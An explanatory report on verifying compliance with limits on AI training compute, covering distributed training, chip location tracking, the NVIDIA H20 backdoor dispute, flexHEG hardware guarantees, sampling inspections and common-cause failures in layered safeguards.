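Training on scattered sites wastes computing. Epoch cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the training compute, so the developer needed 1.5 times as much for the same result. If that pattern continued, n sites would need

1.5^(log₈ n)

times as much, or about six times for 10,000 sites. Rahman's simulated 10^25 run costs about three times as much as one in a single cluster.

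Small sites also can't hold a large model in memory, so the developer has to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient, or divide the model among sites and send much more data between them. Rahman estimates that the simulated run of 10^26 operations would produce a model no better than one from an efficient centralized run of about 2 × 10^25. The developer would break the 10^26 rule without getting the kind of model the rule was written for. Rahman proposes counting a site's memory as well as its speed when deciding whether the owner must register it, which would raise the cost of an illicit 10^25 run by roughly half.

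These costs explain why companies still prefer large single sites. Epoch adds that long connections can fail, the software becomes more complicated, and every site needs its own permits. But nobody currently limits the size of these companies' clusters. A developer that could not legally train a model in one building might accept paying three times the price.

A scattered run also leaves more traces. It needs more chips in total, so a good registry is more likely to show that some are missing, and location checks could find chips far from where they should be. The spending is also hard to hide, because a purchase worth hundreds of millions of dollars involves banks, suppliers and shippers. Rahman expects much less from monitoring internet traffic, because the traffic is encrypted and a site may need no more of it than an ordinary household.

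People may be the best source of evidence. A single cluster can run with a small, trusted team, whereas hundreds of sites need many people to install and repair equipment, and any of them could report what they have seen. Rahman recommends paying people who report illegal training runs. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate has passed, would pay people who report violations of chip export controls. Rewards are less useful against a government that runs the sites itself and can punish anyone who talks.

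Discovery also becomes more likely as the number of sites grows. Suppose, with invented figures, that each site has a 2 percent chance of being found in a given year, independently of the others. With 100 sites, the chance that inspectors find at least one is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87.

Inspectors who find one site can trace the rest through its records, suppliers and staff. Rahman therefore recommends inspections at short notice, and notes that the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear sites 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. Inspectors would do best to visit all the suspected sites at once, because with newer methods, training can continue after some sites are lost.

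## Whom must each party trust when the vendor, the operator and the regulator are rivals?

An American inspector who wants to check NVIDIA chips in a Malaysian data center needs permission from Malaysia's government, cooperation from the operator and a list of serial numbers, probably from NVIDIA. Any of the three may have reason to want the visit to fail. They may also distrust the inspector, who could learn how the operator's customers train their models and pass that information on.

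### What each party controls

Five parties usually have a stake in such a building.

| Party | What it controls | What it fears from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor, such as NVIDIA | Chip design, factory keys, firmware, often the verifier | Customers who resell chips, governments that demand weaker products or copy its designs |
| Operator | Building, passwords, network, power | A vendor or government that can read its customers' work or stop its machines |
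| Host state, such as Malaysia | Entry to the country, electricity, courts, the power to seize hardware | Inspectors who spy, another country's power to shut down computers its economy uses |
| Regulator, such as the US Commerce Department | Export licenses and penalties | An operator that hides chips, a vendor that overlooks smuggling to make a sale, a host state that gives warning of inspections |
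| Foreign state, such as China | Its own market, inspectors and chip industry | Hidden functions in imported chips, false reports from a rival's data centers |

The regulator has the most to verify but controls almost none of the hardware. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the Commerce Department's export bureau has so few resources that stopping smuggling has proved almost impossible. The regulator therefore depends on the vendor for evidence and on the host state for access. The vendor's control is also limited, because NVIDIA can sign new firmware but the operator usually decides whether to install it.

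### Evidence that convinces only one side

Every piece of evidence has a trusted computing base, and the parties disagree about which components they are willing to assume are sound. Let B(e) be the trusted computing base of evidence e, and let T(P) be the set of components that party P accepts. Then e should convince P only if

B(e) ⊆ T(P),

meaning that P accepts every component in B(e). To convince a second party Q as well, the evidence has to satisfy

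B(e) ⊆ T(P) ∩ T(Q),

where the right-hand side contains only the components that both accept.

Suppose Washington accepts NVIDIA's factory keys and firmware, and Beijing accepts neither. A signed report from a GPU is then good evidence for Washington but worthless to Beijing, even if it is accurate. A Chinese inspector's account of the same GPU might satisfy Beijing, but Washington would reject it. More NVIDIA signatures wouldn't help, because they would all depend on the keys and firmware that Beijing rejects. The two governments would need either separate evidence of the same fact that each trusts, or components that both accept.

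The same feature of a safeguard can reassure one party and worry another. Secure boot on an NVIDIA GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. For a US export official, this means the owner can't quietly remove a restriction, but for a Chinese official it means an American company, subject to American law, decides which firmware runs on chips in Chinese data centers.

Trust also depends on the property in question. A buyer might believe a chip's report of its firmware version but still worry that the firmware leaks data or can stop the chip on command. Attestation can't settle that worry, because a hash identifies code without showing what the code does.

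### The dispute over the H20

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA and demanded that it explain "backdoor" risks in the H20, a reduced-performance chip NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way around a system's normal protections. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely.

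In the statement quoted by TRT World, the regulator gave two reasons. American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips, and, it said, American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. Neither point is evidence of a backdoor in the H20, and the lawmakers' proposal suggests, if anything, that the chips don't have tracking yet.

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. NVIDIA told a Chinese newspaper that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely.

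In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA then went beyond denying that such functions existed and argued against building them. It said that a permanent kill switch in hardware, which would allow a device to be disabled remotely, would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit, and pointed out that hospitals and air-traffic systems use its GPUs. Its historical example was the Clipper Chip, introduced by the US National Security Agency in 1993, which encrypted messages but kept a way for the government to read them. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and it damaged confidence in the systems that used it.

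NVIDIA accepted optional software for monitoring and diagnosis, provided that the user knows about it and consents. That condition protects buyers but works poorly for regulation, because a smuggler won't consent to being monitored.

NVIDIA's denial that its chips have backdoors also shows that a vendor's assurances do little to persuade a party that distrusts the vendor. A statement signed by the chip can't prove that the chip has no backdoor, and publishing the source code wouldn't show Beijing what is in the silicon.

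### Tracking without a kill switch

Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that verifying a chip's location doesn't require the ability to disable it. A chip can answer a timed challenge by signing a random number, and the regulator can respond to a suspicious result by sending inspectors or refusing further exports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that software can verify location with little technical change, since chips already transmit data about their temperature and power use. It says working prototypes exist on H100s.

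The draft that CSIS analyzed makes the same distinction. It prohibits features that could weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip "without due process", and postpones more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study. It also excludes consumer hardware, which answers part of NVIDIA's argument about the many places where people use GPUs.

A Chinese buyer could still see tracking as a first step. In 2025, Representative Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and stop them from starting up without a proper license. He now plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require operating licenses for advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America. The issuer of an expiring license can stop a chip without a shutdown command by declining to renew the license.

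Security engineers have a different objection, which applies even if nobody ever adds a license. Any function with special access to a chip gives attackers another target. A location checker has to receive messages from outside and use the chip's signing key. An attacker who takes it over might falsify the chip's location or reveal it to others, and would also gain any broader privileges the checker has. On some IBM management controllers, a user with a read-only account could gain full control.

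The useful test of a function is what an attacker could do with it, whatever its designers intended. A location check can be much less dangerous than a license check, as proponents say, but it still adds some risk. Buyers bear that risk, while the regulator gets most of the benefit.

### The dispute in 2026

Despite its security complaint about NVIDIA chips, China allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy the H200 in January 2026, the Washington Examiner reported, citing Reuters. The H200 is more powerful than the H20. The decision suggests that Beijing will accept some risk from foreign chips when its companies need them.

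By July, Beijing was objecting to a plan to put three export-control measures into the US defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In November, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the new US rule on remote access to chips (Global Times, 2026, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*). That complaint was about trade and sovereignty, so a technical guarantee that the chips had no backdoor would not have resolved it.

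On November 30, NVIDIA decided to require Fleet Intelligence at non-US neoclouds, a shift from its past opposition to tighter controls, according to Bloomberg's account in Stanciuc. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, notes that the tool is free and quotes the company's aim of combating "possible smuggling and diversion". Operators know the tool is there, as NVIDIA's 2025 argument required, but an operator that has to run it has hardly opted in.

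The GPU location tool that NVIDIA is requiring overseas customers to deploy is neither a built-in GPS locator nor a remote shutdown system, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), a trade item on a Chinese news site. The article added that NVIDIA had not given a start date or explained in detail whether the requirement covers equipment already installed.

On December 3, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with the company's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said NVIDIA had complied with export controls. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether the country could entrust its most sensitive technology to such companies "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before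 the Senate Banking Committee*).

Beijing suspects that NVIDIA's chips serve the US government's interests, while US senators suspect that NVIDIA has let too many of them reach China. A verification system that relies on NVIDIA's own assurances would have trouble satisfying either.

### A design for mutual distrust

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the size of training runs. Each would want proof that the other was complying, but neither would accept reports from equipment that the other had made, or let the other's inspectors read its models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a device, the flexHEG, for roughly this situation. It would surround an AI chip with three additions:

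- **Guarantee processor.** This small general-purpose processor examines the data and instructions that enter and leave the AI chip. It can encrypt data and sign claims about what the chip did.
- **Interlock.** This sits on the chip's connection to the outside and lets the guarantee processor block data as well as observe it.
- **Secure enclosure.** This surrounds both processors and their memory. If it detects tampering, it erases their secrets, including the key that signs the claims. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

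The guarantee processors would authenticate one another and combine their records, so a cluster could prove that a model took fewer than X operations to train without revealing the exact number or how the developer trained it. This would supply the total that no single chip can report, at least for chips that contain the device.

The same hardware could protect a developer and a foreign government from each other. A developer could install a model on flexHEG devices in another country, whose government could then use the model privately and permanently. The devices would prevent that government from copying the model or removing its safeguards.

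To address fears of a kill switch, the design separates the circuits that respond to tampering from the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger them remotely. However, the proposal also suggests that each chip should stop working unless its owner regularly installs a firmware update, for example every three months. Anyone who could withhold the updates could therefore disable the chips when the next one was due, even if the enclosure were perfect.

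A version that only verifies claims would avoid this if it dropped the compulsory updates. It wouldn't stop a country from breaking the agreement, so the agreement would have to be worth keeping. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* includes a simple model of that choice. The agreement is stable if three conditions hold:

- detection is fast enough to keep a cheater's chance of winning the race at or below 75 percent;
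- participants think that an uncoordinated race has at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe;
- they value winning at less than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

A short calculation gives a sense of these figures. Let the existing balance be worth 1, and let both defeat and catastrophe be worth 0. Breaking the agreement is then worth

0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01,

which is almost exactly what keeping it is worth. A government that put the risk of catastrophe at 2 percent would get 1.10 and would be tempted to cheat, however good the evidence against it.

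### Who signs the updates?

In the version that enforces rules, several major states, or a large majority of the participants, would have to sign any change. This threshold signing, with governments as the custodians, would prevent one government from secretly adding a rule that served only itself and make the agreement hard for even a powerful state to abandon. A state that makes its own chips could still leave gradually by producing chips without the device.

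Joint control of updates is risky when chips stop working without them. Suppose that four of five states must sign each update and that chips stop after three months without one. Any two states could then shut down every data center by refusing to sign. Letting chips keep running on the last agreed version would remove that power, but two states that benefited from a security flaw could still block its repair indefinitely.

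One compromise would require fewer signatures for a security fix than for a new rule. The states would then need to check that security fixes contained no hidden rules. The proposal also designates some workloads as irrevocably allowed, which could keep some services running whatever the governments decided.

### Taking chips apart

Open designs help rivals only if the factory builds what the documents describe. Under the flexHEG proposal, experts from each side would review the design and source code together, then take apart a selection of components to compare them with the documents. Taking components apart destroys them, so inspectors can examine only a sample.

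Suppose that somebody has altered 1 percent of a large shipment of chips. If inspectors draw 300 at random and always recognize an altered chip, the chance that they find at least one is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.951,

or about 95 percent. The sample size barely depends on the size of the shipment. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, destroying 300 would cost $9 million, which is 0.3 percent of the value of a shipment of 100,000.

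Rarer alterations are much harder to find. If 0.1 percent of the chips are altered, inspectors need to sample 2,995 chips for the same confidence. If only ten chips out of 100,000 are altered, a sample of 300 has about a 3 percent chance of including one. Sampling is therefore a good defense against large-scale cheating, such as disabling the counters on enough chips for a big training run, but a poor one against a spy who needs only a few altered chips in the right building.

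Inspectors may also miss what they are looking for. If they recognize an altered chip with probability d, and a fraction q of the chips are altered, the chance that n samples expose at least one is

1 − (1 − qd)^n.

If 1 percent of chips have been altered (q = 0.01) and inspecting an altered chip reveals the change half the time (d = 0.5), 300 samples give only a 78 percent chance of finding at least one, and reaching 95 percent takes 598. This formula assumes that inspections succeed or fail independently. If the vendor put the same hidden function in every chip, the first sample would contain it, and a method that missed it there would probably miss it in the other 299.

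One reason to keep the trusted part small is that inspectors then have a realistic chance of checking it completely. The design of a small open root of trust such as Caliptra is also already published, so the vendor has few secrets to lose. A vendor that let a rival state dismantle the accelerator itself might give away its most valuable designs.

Both sides also need to trust the choice of samples. An inspector who chose alone could alter a chip, claim to have selected it at random and accuse the vendor. To choose one of 100,000 chips fairly, numbered from 0 to 99,999, each side can pick a secret number in that range, attach a long random string and publish the hash of the two together. Once both hashes are published, each side reveals its number and string. The two numbers are added, and 100,000 is subtracted if the sum is 100,000 or more. For example, 61,204 and 77,910 add up to 139,114,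 which selects chip 39,114. Neither side can steer the result if the other picked at random, because each had to commit to its number before seeing the other's. Without the random string, a computer could hash all 100,000 numbers and find the one that matched. A side that refuses to reveal its number should count as having failed the inspection.

### Equipment from both sides

Two governments could also supply their own measuring equipment. Suppose China wants to count the data passing between racks in an American data center. If each country puts its own meter on the same cable, each can rely on its own reading. If the readings disagreed, both countries would know that something was wrong, but not which meter was at fault.

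The American operator would worry that the Chinese meter might send more than a count. The operator could require the meter to report only through a gateway that passes short messages in an agreed format. The meter would sign each message without encrypting it, so the Americans could read the count but not change it undetected. They could still block the message, so the agreement would have to treat missing readings as a possible violation.

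The Americans could also dismantle some of the meters before using the rest. Suppose China delivers 20, and the Americans choose ten at random to dismantle. If five of the 20 contain a hidden transmitter, the chance that all five escape inspection is about 1.6 percent. If only one does, the chance that it escapes is 50 percent. The Chinese would then want to watch the installation of the remaining ten and seal them, since the Americans could otherwise modify them afterwards.

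The flexHEG proposal's plan for the guarantee processor goes further than separate meters. Under an international agreement, the factories would separate production of the key components from their other work and accept extensive outside oversight. An international body would register all powerful AI chips and help develop a new design that the participants had jointly approved. This could satisfy the condition that both sides accept every component in the base, but it would require rivals to cooperate closely on the technology they are competing over.

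### From paper to hardware

Signed attestation and confidential computing are on the market, and the open roots of trust Caliptra and OpenTitan have published designs that a guarantee processor could build on. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes the complete flexHEG as still conceptual and recommends pursuing simpler licenses and fixed sets in parallel.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers changes ranging from new circuits inside the accelerator to retrofitted hardware, firmware and software. An early version might use a custom network card as the guarantee processor for a whole server, with locks, seals and cameras instead of a sophisticated enclosure. This version could be ready sooner, but the host state or operator would control much of the physical protection.

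*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* estimates that very strong physical security and sophisticated verification could take "several years" to develop. CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years was for adequate security at leading firms, which is less demanding than building equipment that rival states would both accept. If governments needed an agreement before such equipment was ready, they would have to start with chips whose production no rival had overseen. Under the flexHEG proposal, that system would be temporary while they built a better one.

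## Do mechanisms at several layers amount to defense in depth?

Governments that can't yet get chips they fully trust may hope to compensate by combining several imperfect mechanisms. Engineers call this defense in depth. If one safeguard fails, the others still serve the purpose. Whether this works depends less on how many mechanisms there are than on whether a violator must defeat all of them or just one, and on whether a single event could defeat several at once.

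### Links and safeguards

Consider the claim that a chip took no part in an unlicensed training run. A signed activity log supports this claim only if the chip's key is secret, its firmware is sound and the server's CPU delivered every entry. These are links in a chain, because a fault in any of them makes the log unreliable. If each link fails 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, the log is unreliable with probability

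1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27.

Now suppose the regulator has three separate ways to discover the run: the log, a power meter and an employee who might report it. Each misses 10 percent of illegal runs, again independently. A run escapes only if all three miss it, which has probability

0.1³ = 0.001.

The chain fails about 270 times as often as the set of safeguards, although its parts are just as reliable. A fourth link would raise the chain's failure rate to 34 percent, while a fourth safeguard would reduce the chance of escape to one in 10,000.

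Much of what looks like layered protection in a data center fails if any one component fails. For example, a server's composite report may cover its CPUs, eight GPUs and four switches, and the regulator needs every one of them to be sound. Checking them all is worthwhile, since a compromised component could otherwise go unnoticed, but it doesn't give any of them a backup.

Most safeguards are themselves chains, which fail if any link fails. If two safeguards each have three links that independently fail 10 percent of the time, both safeguards fail at once about 7 percent of the time. A single safeguard with only one such link would do nearly as well, failing 10 percent of the time.

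### Preventing a violation and detecting it

A chip that refuses to run without a license prevents a violation, while a power meter can only help someone detect one. Prevention works even when nobody is watching, but it can also stop honest owners from using their chips. If a chip needs approval from three separate servers, each unavailable 1 percent of the time, it will be idle about 3 percent of the time.

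Detection interferes less with honest work, but it helps only if somebody acts on the alarm in time. A regulator who discovers a 100-day training run on day 20 can still stop it. If the discovery comes a week after the run ends, the owner already has the model and may have copied it.

Detection can also protect a preventive mechanism, as when inspectors look for tampering on chips that enforce licenses. Inspection is a separate safeguard only if the inspectors can recognize tampering without relying on the chip's own report.

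### Why shared failures dominate

The 0.1 percent figure assumes that the three safeguards fail independently. A common-cause failure is a single event or flaw that defeats several safeguards at once. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the nuclear industry has led the study of these failures since the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975.

The simplest tool is the beta-factor model. It attributes a fraction β of each component's failures to a shared cause and treats the rest as independent. As PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains, it assumes that the shared cause disables every component in the group. If n safeguards each fail with probability p, they all fail with probability of roughly

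βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

With three safeguards, p = 0.1 and a tenth of failures shared, this gives

0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.0107,

or 1.07 percent. That is eleven times the figure for independent safeguards.

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.00% |

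Each new safeguard divides the independent part by eleven but leaves the shared part, βp, unchanged, so adding safeguards cannot bring the total below 1 percent. Halving the shared fraction would reduce the total for three safeguards from 1.07 to 0.59 percent.

Even if only 1 percent of failures are shared, shared causes account for about half of the cases in which all three safeguards fail. If each safeguard fails just 1 percent of the time, a shared fraction of one in 10,000 has the same effect.

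The model is crude, because a shared cause might disable two safeguards and spare the third, and β is hard to estimate. But the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a useful way to find components at risk of failing together, which is to group those that are similar in such things as mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Eight GPUs in one server are similar in all four respects.

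### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Separate teams could build the safeguards in the hope of avoiding shared failures. Software engineers tried this with multi-version programming, in which several teams each write their own version of a program and a computer accepts the majority's answer. The case for this method assumed that the versions would fail independently. Some advocates argued that each version could therefore be less reliable, and one suggested buying mail-order software from hobbyists.

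Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities separately write the same program, which read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a trusted reference version.

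Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. Yet at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, at least two would have failed together on about 127 tests.

About half of the faults affected more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Using students from two universities didn't prevent shared faults, since every one in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both. One explanation Knight and Leveson suggest is that some parts of a problem are harder, so people make similar mistakes there even when they work apart.

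The experiment covered one problem, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded only that multi-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless. Some of its proponents objected. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what the experiment had done.

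More testing can't always show whether safeguards fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence when a system has to be extremely reliable. A regulator is in an even worse position, because there will never be enough known attempts to break a training rule to measure how often the safeguards fail together.

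Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) says that cheap AI-written code has revived interest in the method. A regulator could now commission several versions of the software that appraises attestation reports. But if one AI model wrote them all, they might well share the same mistakes.

### Diversity against an attacker

*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) argues that these lessons from accidents also apply to deliberate attacks. An attacker acts on purpose, but the defender still doesn't know when the next attack will come or whether it will work, and a probability can describe that uncertainty. However, an estimate for a one-off attack by a hostile government will rest mostly on judgment.

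They think claims of independence are rarely, if ever, correct. But they point out that in experiments, systems built from several versions were still much more reliable on average than single versions. Dependence reduces the benefit of a second safeguard but doesn't necessarily remove it.

Littlewood and Strigini describe three increasingly ambitious ways to reduce dependence between safeguards. Designers can separate the safeguards, for instance by giving them different power supplies and development teams. They can force diversity by requiring different methods. Or they can tailor each safeguard to be strong against the threats most likely to get past the others.

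Safeguards chosen to cover each other's gaps can catch more violations than independent ones. Suppose two checks each miss 10 percent of violations. Together they miss 10 percent if they miss the same violations, 1 percent if their misses are independent, and none if each catches everything the other misses. For example, a power meter can show that a supposedly idle server is busy even if its activity log has been falsified, although the meter can't identify the model being trained. Adding the meter would help much more than adding a second log from the same vendor.

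### A proposal with six layers

The most developed case for redundancy in compute governance is the 2025 RAND working paper by Baker and colleagues. It proposes six "largely independent" ways for states to check rules on AI work that uses thousands of chips for months:

1. security features in the AI chips, such as secure boot and signed records of what the chips computed;
2. network taps, separate devices that copy a sample of the data passing between chips;
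3. analog sensors, which measure such things as power use, combined with trusted computers that rerun samples of the declared work;
4. whistleblower programs;
5. interviews with staff;
6. intelligence gathering by national agencies.

Here, "layer" means a complete set of checks, not a level of the physical system. Each layer has to establish that the owner described its declared work accurately, that this work obeyed the rules, that the declared data centers did nothing else, and that no undeclared data centers exist. A violator can get past a layer by escaping any one of these four checks, but the other five layers can still detect the violation.

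Defense in depth therefore depends on the number of sound layers behind the worst-covered check. Baker and colleagues make the same point when they call the least robust check the "weak link" of the whole system. The search for undeclared data centers may well be that link, because a tap or a power meter in a known building reveals nothing about an unknown one. This check has to rely instead on tracking chips from the factory onward, or on sealed servers that block forbidden work. Chips that lock themselves offer only partial redundancy, because someone first has to find the factories and perhaps the older chips by other means.

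| Evidence | What it shows best | What may escape it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip records | The code, data and model a chip used | Work on chips that lack the feature or whose security has failed | Current chips are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Traffic that avoids the tap or that nobody can decrypt | Nobody has solved the analysis |
| Power and other sensors | How hard known chips are working | Violations smaller than the margin of error | Power use doesn't translate simply into operations |
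| Inspections | Missing equipment, tampering | Hidden sites | Finding the sites and getting in |
| Whistleblowers | Violations that many people know about | Violations by a small, loyal team | Effectiveness is hard to predict |

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that violators can probably get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They note that, by Intel's count, 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technology. If existing AI chips' security features prove inadequate, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

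External devices avoid that expense, but a tap on a connection that carries 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would have to sample the data or analyze it on the spot. The whistleblower programs and interviews could start soonest, since they need no new technology. Whistleblowers contributed to roughly $2 billion in fines by the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2023, although those cases didn't involve a state determined to keep its employees quiet.

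### What the six layers share

The on-chip layer depends on the vendor for the chip's design, firmware and keys. The external devices reduce this dependence but don't end it. An engineer would have to modify the vendor's proprietary connections to tap everything that passes between GPUs, and an analyst has to know the chip's true speed and efficiency to interpret power readings. A hidden function in the chip could also affect the trusted computers if they use the same model. Baker and colleagues suggest rerunning the work on other hardware as a check.

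All the technical layers also need sound *firmware* and other software. Baker and colleagues note that the layers share security problems, which may have common solutions. One small, thoroughly examined operating system for the taps, sensors and trusted computers would probably be safer than three rushed ones, but a flaw in it would affect all three kinds of device.

Separate keys are easier to arrange. If the taps and meters sign with their own keys, stealing a chipmaker's key need not affect them. However, reading encrypted traffic from a tap also requires the decryption key. Confidential computing, which strengthens the on-chip layer, can therefore make the taps, another of the six layers, useless. One suggested solution is to use confidential computing only for occasional tests on a small fraction of the hardware.

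Every mechanism except intelligence gathering depends on the *operator's* cooperation. The chips, taps and sensors are in its building. It also has to make staff available for interviews and, in Baker and colleagues' version of the whistleblower program, send employees on regular visits to an office that the verifier controls.

Inspectors support every technical layer. They look for signs of tampering on the chips and on sealed taps and sensors, and check for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. Everyone will notice if the operator expels them, but if it deceives them, three layers may become less reliable without anybody realizing.

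The layers that rely on people also share a weakness. A small, carefully chosen and closely watched team could defeat whistleblower programs, interviews and much human intelligence gathering. Keeping a team that small is hard while large projects involve hundreds of people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credited 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini credited 1,254. But Baker and colleagues warn that AI could reduce the number of people needed, which would weaken all three layers at once.

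An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose each of the six layers misses 30 percent of violations. If they were independent, a violation would escape all six with probability 0.3⁶, or 0.07 percent. Suppose instead that the three technical layers form one group and the three based on people form another, that half of the failures within each group are shared, and that the two groups are independent. A whole group then fails with probability

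0.15 + 0.15³ ≈ 0.153,

and both groups fail about 2.3 percent of the time. That is 32 times as often as for independent layers, though still far better than relying on any one layer.

By the same figures, a regulator with only the technical group would miss about 15 percent of violations. Adding three more technical layers with the same shared weakness would barely change that, but adding a whistleblower program would reduce it to 4.6 percent.

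### An adversary who looks for the shared weakness

A fixed value of β, like the arithmetic of chains, suits accidents better than attacks, because an owner who wants to break a rule will look for a weakness that defeats several safeguards at once. If there are ten possible weaknesses of this kind and each has a 1 percent chance of working, the owner has almost a 10 percent chance of finding at least one that works.

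The owner can also buy the same chips and meters and practice an attack on them in private until it works. Testing in advance whether 300 employees will keep a secret is much harder, because a failed test may expose the plan. This is a reason to value evidence from people even if its average detection rate is lower than that of hardware mechanisms.

Keeping the safeguards secret helps, but it also prevents outside experts from finding flaws. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details for scrutiny and keeping others confidential, so that a violator can't be sure what it has to defeat.

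A violation can also be split between checks. Suppose a regulator accepts that it may overlook 4,000 chips' worth of work in declared data centers and another 4,000 in undeclared ones. An owner could use both allowances, for a total of 8,000 chips' worth. Baker and colleagues propose a safety margin, such as setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit.

### The cost of false alarms

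False alarms add up across detectors, as they do across the components of a server. Suppose six detectors each raise a false alarm at an honest data center 2 percent of the time in a year. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 0.114.

With 100 honest data centers, the regulator should expect to wrongly suspect about 11 each year. If it acts only when at least two detectors flag the same data center, and the false alarms are independent, the expected number falls to about 0.6.

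Requiring two detectors to agree reduces detection only slightly if the detectors are good. If six independent detectors each catch 70 percent of violations, the chance that at least two catch a given violation is 98.9 percent, compared with 99.9 percent for at least one. If each catches only 30 percent, requiring two reduces detection from 88 to 58 percent. A regulator with weak detectors would miss too many violations if it ignored isolated alarms, so it needs an inexpensive way to follow them up. Baker and colleagues list escalating responses, from asking for clarification to demanding a temporary pause or imposing partial penalties.

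Power monitoring shows how hard it can be to set the threshold for an alarm. The verifier measures how long the chips were active, then calculates how much of that time the declared work explains:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization).

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a workload achieves. An H100 can perform about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour at peak speed. At 40 percent utilization, a declared run of 10^24 operations accounts for about 700,000 chip-hours. If the meters record a million chip-hours, about 300,000 are unaccounted for.

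The owner might have used those hours for a secret run, or its engineers might have achieved only 28 percent utilization, which would explain the full million. If the regulator insists on 40 percent, it will accuse some honest but inefficient owners. If it accepts 28 percent, an efficient cheat can use 30 percent of the chip time for other work. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing more detailed power patterns and helping owners reach the expected efficiency, which would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

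### Does faster discovery of flaws make joint failures likelier?

More than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. Researchers found most of them with the help of AI, according to the security firm VulnCheck, cited in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026). *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) advises security teams to prioritize flaws by whether attackers are using them as well as by severity scores.

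The longer layers go with known flaws unrepaired, the more time they spend vulnerable at once. Suppose three layers each have a known, unrepaired flaw for 5 percent of the year, at unrelated times. All three would be vulnerable together for about one hour a year. If each share doubles to 10 percent, the overlap rises eightfold, to almost nine hours.

An owner who benefits from the flaws can make the overlap much longer by delaying repairs until all three layers are vulnerable. AI tools may also find the same mistake in several products that share code, and the layers' periods of vulnerability would then be related.

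The evidence so far is mixed on how much AI helps people exploit vulnerabilities as well as find them. In July, a VulnCheck researcher said AI was helping people more with finding flaws than with exploiting them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both.

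Greig (2026) reports in *Google*, an article on those findings, that monthly vulnerability disclosures more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. Google's researchers attributed the increase mainly to attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws, rather than to a surge in flaws that vendors didn't yet know about. In one case, an AI agent found a flaw in remote-access software, and hackers were exploiting it within four days of its disclosure.

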